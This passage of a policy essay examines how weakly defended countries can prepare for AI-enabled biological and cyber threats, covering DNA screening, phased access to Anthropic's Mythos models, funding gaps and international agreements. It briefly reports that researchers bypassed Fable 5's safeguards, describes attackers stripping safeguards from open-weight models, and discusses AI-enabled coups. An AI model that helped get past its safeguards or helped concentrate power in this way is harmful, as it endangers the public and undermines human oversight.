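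The pressure may not always have fallen on the right countries. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms in 182 countries, asking for companies whose real owners nobody could trace. Firms in traditional tax havens followed the identification rules much better than firms in rich countries such as the United States. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria so that it would normally review the least developed countries in this way only if they posed a significant risk.

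The United States has used access to its airports to press other countries to improve their aviation safety regulation. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Two years later the United States began to assess whether other countries' regulators met international safety standards. If a regulator fails the assessment, that country's airlines can't add flights to the United States. India lost its top rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015, after hiring more inspectors. Thailand lost its top rating in 2015 and took more than nine years to regain it.

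The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines. Its first list, in 2006, included nearly every airline certified in the DRC, and Congolese airlines were still banned in 2025. The ban protects people flying to Europe, but Congolese passengers still have to use those airlines at home. The ban has apparently not been enough to fix the DRC's regulator, which has little money and operates in a country at war.

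Shipowners can register a vessel in a country they have no other connection with, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have some of the largest registries. In 1982 European governments agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports, whatever flag they flew, and to detain dangerous ones. Inspectors detained more than 9% of the ships they checked in 2000 but about 3% in 2019. Liberia is one of the world's poorest countries, but it now has a good inspection record. A company in Virginia runs its registry, and shipowners' fees pay for it. This suggests a poor country can meet high standards if rich customers need it to and pay for the work.

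Shipowners who don't need European ports can ignore this pressure. Since 2022, many tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have registered in countries like Gabon and the Comoros, and some have used fraudulent registries. Their owners can stay in business because buyers elsewhere still accept the oil.

Port inspections and airline bans work because ships and planes have to arrive somewhere, and the destination country can refuse them. Countries get no such chance to stop a laboratory accident elsewhere, or a file of model weights, which anyone can copy over the internet. Synthetic DNA does have to arrive by post, but customs officers can't identify the contents of a tiny tube by looking at it, so the check has to happen at the supplier.

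### How far producers' rules protect everyone else

Large buyers can put similar pressure on DNA suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. If the United States required screening for its whole market, suppliers in any country would have to comply or lose those customers. They think this could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. But the policy issued in November covers only federally funded buyers, and NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers still have little reason to pay for screening.

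Rules for closed AI models could have effects beyond the countries that adopt them. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon can refuse users in Kenya as well as the United States, even if Kenya has no AI law. This is why NTI advises governments in the Global South to press for strict rules in the countries that develop AI, while also improving their own. For frontier models, such rules could protect people in the roughly 103 countries without an AI strategy sooner than if each country had to write its own.

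But people in those countries don't vote for the governments that write the rules. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, a safeguard that did not cover people elsewhere. A rule against biological weapons protects everyone because the people who write it fear an epidemic too, but they have less reason to worry about what a model does only to foreigners.

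Making companies pay for harm abroad could give them a reason to prevent it. Tran examines nuclear accident treaties, which make a reactor's operator liable even if it did nothing wrong. One of them, the Paris Convention, provides at least €700 million of cover from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from its member states together. Similar minimums for AI could shut out countries with little capital and weak insurance markets. It would also be hard to decide who should pay when a small company in a poor country has adapted a model that a huge foreign company built.

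### Whether AI-enabled coups would spread

The prediction that AI-enabled coups will happen first in countries with few safeguards mainly concerns countries that use frontier models but don't make them. Courts and parliaments there are often weaker, and a foreign company or government might help a small group take power in return for minerals or military bases. There are precedents for such interference. The United Fruit Company lobbied against Guatemala's elected government before a CIA-backed coup overthrew it in 1954. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

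The new rulers might also support their foreign backers at the United Nations. The prediction is plausible about who would suffer first, but past coups give little reason to expect a spread to strong democracies. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023, but no coup followed in any long-established democracy. Even the apparent spread among neighbours may come from shared problems such as poverty and insurgency. A 2018 statistical study by Michael Miller, Michael Joseph and Dorothy Ohl found little evidence that coups spread between countries.

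AI could make the past a poor guide by reducing the number of people a coup requires. A general who tried to seize power in Denmark today would need thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and most of them would probably refuse. If AI systems did much of their work, whoever controlled the systems could manage with far fewer. But rich countries are likely to automate their armies and ministries first, so this danger might appear there before it did in a poor country with little to automate. Plotters in a rich country could learn something from a coup abroad, but their own attempt wouldn't depend on one.

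The harm to other countries would also depend on where the coup took place. A dictator in a small country with no AI industry could do terrible things to the people there without threatening anyone far away, but one who seized power in the United States or China would control many of the companies that make the world's most capable models.

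## Whether defences can reach the least protected countries in time

Rules in the countries that build AI can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably can't stop it, so weakly defended countries have to prepare before the delay ends. For hacking, they have about half a year, which is the lag between closed and open-weight models. That is enough time to install many software updates, but not to train a nurse or build a laboratory.

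### What three strategies offer a country with few specialists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. In Toner's summary, governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks.

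Controls that keep dangerous AI models away from criminals appeal to countries with few specialists because other people do the work. If no criminal can get hold of a model, a hospital in Malawi is as safe from it as one in Denmark. But this protection lasts only as long as the controls hold. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. AI is becoming harder to control in a similar way, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today often runs on a gaming chip a couple of years later. If the controls failed, a weak country that had relied on them would have no defences of its own against attackers.

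Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare defences. Power companies could learn what attacks to expect, and security firms could build the newest models into their products. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve disease surveillance and pay for drugs that work against many viruses. Toner would also try to lengthen the buffer by keeping the newest models private for a while and forecasting dangerous capabilities.

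The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When malicious programs began to spread over the internet, companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders routinely use them. Resilience also helps against attacks that involve no AI.

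Resilience should suit weak countries, since a better laboratory is useful even if nobody ever builds a weapon with AI. But the governments with the most work to do are the least able to do it. Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience needs new laws, funding, early warning and cooperation between many agencies, and they doubt that the US federal government is good at any of this. A ministry with two computer specialists will find it much harder. Toner concedes that a buffer could be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking.

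A third strategy is to give defenders the strongest models before anyone else has them. This helps weak countries mainly because a fix for widely used software is available to everyone, including people without access to the model that found the flaw. The main weakness is that somebody has to choose which defenders get early access, and an AI company will naturally start with large organisations it already knows, in countries its own government trusts.

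### How access to Claude Mythos widened

Anthropic tried this strategy with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld because of its hacking ability. Adrian and colleagues report that Mythos Preview scored 84% on a test of attacking the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for the previous best model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave the model to eleven partners and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free.

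Other institutions asked to join almost immediately. Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by number of customers, had applied by late April, when most of the country's big banks were still outside the programme, according to the news site TechCentral. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that three Indian payment companies, Razorpay, Pine Labs and the owner of Paytm, also wanted access to test their systems. India's national payments body made a similar request, according to Retail Banker International.

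Rich countries also had trouble getting access to Mythos. In Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access. Euro-area finance ministers demanded access after learning that no EU institution could see what the model found, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Semafor reports that Anthropic turned down EU regulators, while three Japanese banks reportedly got the model after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. If that is right, diplomatic connections, which the poorest countries have few of, helped to determine who could defend themselves.

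Access has widened a good deal since then. The table lists the main changes. Its sources are Anthropic's announcements, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) for the release of Fable 5, and MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) for the American restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | What a small bank outside the United States could newly use |
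|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Just over 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Fixes for the flaws they find |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join, from more than 15 countries | More fixes, perhaps from its own suppliers |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone, with high-risk cyber requests blocked | Fable 5, for three days |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nothing |
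| 30 June | The government lifts its restrictions | Fable 5 again, gradually |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 starts to run inside Claude Security, a product that scans code | Scans of its own code, if it has an Enterprise plan |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for direct access to Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 for defensive work, after approval |

The June expansion mostly reached rich countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a *Financial Times* list of fifteen countries with new partners, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. India is the only country on the list that is not rich. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also reportedly joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Most of the new partners also provide critical infrastructure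 to other countries, so their work could protect people in countries with no partner.

The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a bad sign for any country that plans to rely on another country's defences. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Washington responded by barring foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked at Anthropic (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). More than 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back first (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Partners abroad had to wait while Anthropic worked out their access with the US government.

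### When attackers caught up

Fable 5 made most of Mythos 5's abilities available to the public in June, except for the most dangerous cyber work. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block that work. OpenAI had announced cyber models with broadly similar abilities soon after Mythos Preview, and it too limited them to approved users.

Safeguards don't protect anyone from an open-weight model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many competitors would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and might release them without protection against misuse. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had caught up on cyber tasks with the best closed models available around the time Mythos was announced. It may well have been weaker than Mythos Preview itself, but it could already produce working attacks on Firefox.

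The half-year estimate fits this case fairly well. Large technology companies had 182 days with Mythos between 7 April and 6 October. A small bank that needed to use the model directly had to wait until 6 October, and by then attackers had a capable model that nobody could take away from them.

### What a small bank or ministry received

Software fixes made by other organisations were the most valuable help that small institutions received. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. When Microsoft or Apple fixes one of these flaws, a rural health ministry can have the fix the same week without paying for a security team, which is how a best-shot good should work.

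Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the software flaws that AI models find. The repairs also don't reach software that only one institution uses. Google, for example, has no reason to examine an old loan system that a local company wrote for a small bank.

FinDev Gateway, a website for people who provide financial services to the poor, found no clear answer to whether Glasswing would help small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile money companies. Its *FinDev Guide to Mythos* also describes a July 2024 attack on a technology company that served hundreds of small Indian banks. Customers of nearly 300 institutions temporarily lost access to digital payments or couldn't withdraw cash. If a model had found the flaw in that company's systems first, the company could have fixed it and protected all of those institutions. The quickest way to help small banks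 may therefore be to give their suppliers access to such a model.

Direct access is now much easier to get. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. The lowest, for defensive work, is open to organisations and individuals on ordinary paid plans, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. An applicant must prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that staff log in with a second step, such as a code. It must also replace the digital keys its programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December.

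A competent small bank could meet these conditions, but Bangladesh Bank, which had no firewall on its payment computers in 2016, might have struggled. The higher levels, for people who test defences by attacking them, have requirements such as professional certificates, background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for the highest level. Such conditions make sense for a tool that could do serious damage, but they favour organisations that are already well run.

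The cost of the model is probably a smaller obstacle than staffing. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Suppose a bank has a million lines of code, each ten tokens long. Having the model read all of it twenty times and write five million tokens of findings would have cost $5,625 at the original price and would cost $1,800 now.

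But if the scan found 200 possible flaws and each took a day to check, repair and test, the bank's only programmer would be busy for most of a year. Standard Bank in South Africa has more than 350 security specialists and could finish in a day. The model can write many of the repairs, which might cut the time a lot, but someone still has to check that a repair doesn't stop customers from getting their money.

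StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes up to $100,000 in credits for each smaller US state, local, tribal or territorial government, along with weekly training from Anthropic's engineers. One state's security team reportedly found more than 40 flaws in a few hours. A small ministry in a poor country would need much the same free access and training.

Security companies offer another route. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these companies' products can run the model in the background and give customers only the result, such as a suggested repair. Customers can't ask for an attack, so the companies can safely serve people Anthropic hasn't checked. This would suit an institution with few specialists very well, if it can afford the product.

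### Whether broader access would have helped more

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that companies should have opened these models to defenders much sooner. He reasons that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so they gain less from AI than defenders, who were losing. Serious attackers also avoid closed models, where the developer can watch and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months older, strip out its safeguards and train it further for hacking.

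If Saxe is right, restrictions mostly keep good tools away from people like Capitec's security staff. The argument is strong for a bank like Capitec, which had the people to use Mythos and was waiting for permission. Saxe also wants American companies to publish better open-weight models, mainly so that the United States and other democracies don't come to depend on Chinese ones. Open-weight models also benefit weak states because no foreign government can switch off a copy they already have.

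The argument is weaker for institutions that wouldn't use the tools, because the number of defenders matters less than how many of them act. Suppose a country has 1,000 clinics with the same faulty software, and 900 of them use AI to find and fix the fault. Attackers can use AI to search for the other 100, and Google's computing power does nothing to protect those clinics. In a poor country, 100 clinics might be protected and 900 exposed. Saxe accepts that what matters is who adopts the technology and how fast. AI use is still low in many poor countries.

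Saxe wrote in July that AI had so far mostly improved familiar attacks, with no sudden crisis. The weaknesses he most wants defenders to fix are also old: outdated software, logins that need only a password, and networks with no internal barriers. A country can fix all of these without Mythos, but it needs technicians and a government that makes the work a priority. Broader access seems worth having, but it would probably help the least protected countries less than Saxe's argument implies.

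### Which defences a country can copy or buy

A weak country can copy or buy defences instead of inventing its own. After September 2001, airports almost everywhere adopted similar security checks, because copying a procedure is far easier than designing one. The important question is how much a country must still provide after it has copied or bought a defence.

| Defence | How a weak country could get it | What it would still have to provide |
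|---|---|---|
| Automatic software updates | Copy, at almost no cost | Devices that still receive updates, and an internet connection |
| A second step when logging in | Copy, usually by changing a setting | An administrator, and phones or security keys for staff |
| Software that screens DNA orders | Copy | Suppliers willing to use it, and someone to receive reports |
| Round-the-clock security monitoring | Buy from a foreign company | Yearly fees, and staff who can act on a warning |
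| Masks, tests and vaccines | Buy, if there are enough | Storage, transport and people to distribute them |
| Laboratories | Buy the equipment | Technicians, supplies, electricity and sample transport |
| Nurses, disease investigators and network engineers | Train at home | Teachers, years of work and salaries that persuade people to stay |

Automatic updates come closest to a defence that reaches everyone. The software's maker writes a fix once, and a computer in a village clinic can install it overnight without anyone's help, so a country with no specialists benefits almost as much as one with thousands.

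Even so, many computers don't get security updates. Some run pirated or unsupported software. Microsoft ended free security updates for most Windows 10 computers in October 2025, and a clinic that can't afford a new machine may keep using the old one for years. Hospital scanners and power-station controls often can't update themselves, since a failed update could stop them working. Updates can also do harm. The hackers behind NotPetya spread it through updates to Ukrainian tax software, and a faulty update caused the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

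Laboratories and trained staff are at the other extreme. A donor can fly a testing machine to Bunia in a day, but when the standard Ebola test there missed the 2026 outbreak, someone had to notice that the negative results didn't fit the illness. Field epidemiology programmes, which teach health workers to investigate outbreaks, run a basic course of about three months and an advanced one of two years. A half-year buffer would leave just enough time for the basic course, but not for the advanced course or a nursing degree.

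Buying defences from abroad can also make a country dependent on the supplier. A government that pays a foreign company to guard its tax records may never train people who could take over, and it loses its protection if it can no longer afford the company's prices or the company's home government blocks the service. Depending on a supplier is still better than having no protection, and the risk is smaller if the contract includes training local staff.

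Technology might eventually make weak institutions matter less. A drug that worked against whole families of viruses would help a doctor who didn't know which virus a patient had. A vaccine that didn't need refrigeration could reach clinics without reliable electricity. AI could speed up research on both. Rich countries could pay for this work for their own benefit and still help poor ones, though poor countries can wait a long time for products that already exist, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines.

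The buffer for cyberattacks is short, but many of the defences can be copied quickly. Biological defences take longer to put in place, and it is harder to say how much of the buffer is left. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning that its Deep Research tool, released in early 2025, was close to giving such help. If that is right, weak countries have had nearly two years to prepare. During that time the United States ended most of its foreign aid programmes, including many that paid for disease surveillance, so some countries may be less prepared now than when the buffer began.

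### Who would pay

A rich country can gain from paying for defences abroad even if it doesn't care about the people there. Suppose better laboratories in one poor country cost $50 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a pandemic by one in 100,000. If a pandemic would cost a rich country $1 trillion, the laboratories are worth $10 million a year to it. Ten such countries would together gain $100 million a year, twice the cost.

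But none of them would pay the whole $50 million for a gain of $10 million. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $5 million and come out $5 million ahead. Each could gain more, however, by leaving the other nine to pay. If fewer than five were willing to contribute, each share would exceed $10 million and the programme would collapse. This free-riding happens even though everyone agrees that the laboratories are worth the money.

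Rich countries also have other ways to protect themselves. A government that can buy vaccines for its own people or close its borders gains less from funding a laboratory abroad, and it can show voters what the money spent at home bought. Writing for the IMF, Adrian and colleagues make a similar argument about companies. They argue that banks spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society, because much of the harm from a failure falls on others, and that governments therefore have to step in.

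Aid may also increase spending on defences by less than donors intend. If a government spends $20 million a year on laboratories and receives another $30 million for them, it may cut its own spending to $5 million and build roads with the difference. Laboratory spending then rises by $15 million instead of $30 million. That could be sensible for the country, which may need roads more. A donor can reduce the problem by paying only if the government maintains its own spending, but the poorest governments may spend little on laboratories to begin with.

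How many countries donors need to cover depends on what they fund. Better laboratories in one country make outbreaks there less dangerous, whatever happens elsewhere. But if donors pay for DNA screening in nineteen countries out of twenty, an attacker can still order from the twentieth. Funding surveillance in a single country can therefore bring some benefit, while safeguards that attackers can avoid by going to another country may achieve little until almost every country adopts them.

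Spending is far below the estimated need. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, was set up that year to provide some of it. In its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, it awarded $885 million across 75 countries. That is about $440 million a year, or roughly 4% of the estimate. It set aside another $500 million for its third round. The gap would still be large even if recipients and other donors added several times as much, as the Fund expects.

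Money for cyber defence often comes after an attack. The United States promised Costa Rica $25 million in 2023, the year after the ransomware group Conti shut down computer systems at the country's finance ministry. That was a substantial sum for a country of five million people, and it helped pay for a national centre to watch for further attacks. A similar centre in 2021 might have prevented some of the damage.

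Fixing shared software avoids much of the free-riding problem, because one donor can pay for all of it. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source programs. Those programs run on computers in almost every country, so even the poorest countries could benefit without applying for anything. Anthropic has a commercial reason to encourage heavy use of its models, but that doesn't make the repairs less useful. Laboratories have no similar shortcut, because each country needs its own.

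### What international agreements would deliver

The WHO Pandemic Agreement would do the most for weak states, but mainly after a pandemic had begun. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025 without its most contested part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them during a pandemic. At least half of that share would be free, and the rest would be sold at affordable prices.

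If those manufacturers produced a billion doses of vaccine in the first six months, WHO would get 200 million, enough to give two doses to 100 million people, or most of the population of the DRC. That would be a big improvement on 2021, when poor countries had to wait for whatever rich ones didn't want, but it would still leave most people in poor countries unprotected for many months.

The agreement is not yet in force. Countries can't sign it until WHO's members adopt the annex, which they had hoped to do by May 2026, and sixty must then ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026. The agreement asks countries to improve surveillance and creates a way to coordinate funding, but it doesn't commit any rich country to a particular payment, so a government that wanted a better laboratory next year would still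 have to find the money elsewhere.

The proposals on AI are at a much earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Weak states would at least take part in negotiations at the UN, whereas they have no say when Anthropic and the US government decide who gets Mythos. They could ask for early warning of dangerous releases or access to defensive models. Countries have not yet agreed what the framework would contain.

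A week later Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the countries that build frontier models, so an agreement there could change how companies release these models. The poorest countries are not members, although the African Union has had a seat since 2023.

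Of the compact's measures, disclosure would probably help weak states most directly. If a company had to report that its model could break into a common type of hospital system, Malawi's health ministry could learn of the danger at the same time as Britain's. Malawi would then need a technician to disconnect or repair the machines, and the compact's four aims don't include funding for that person's salary.
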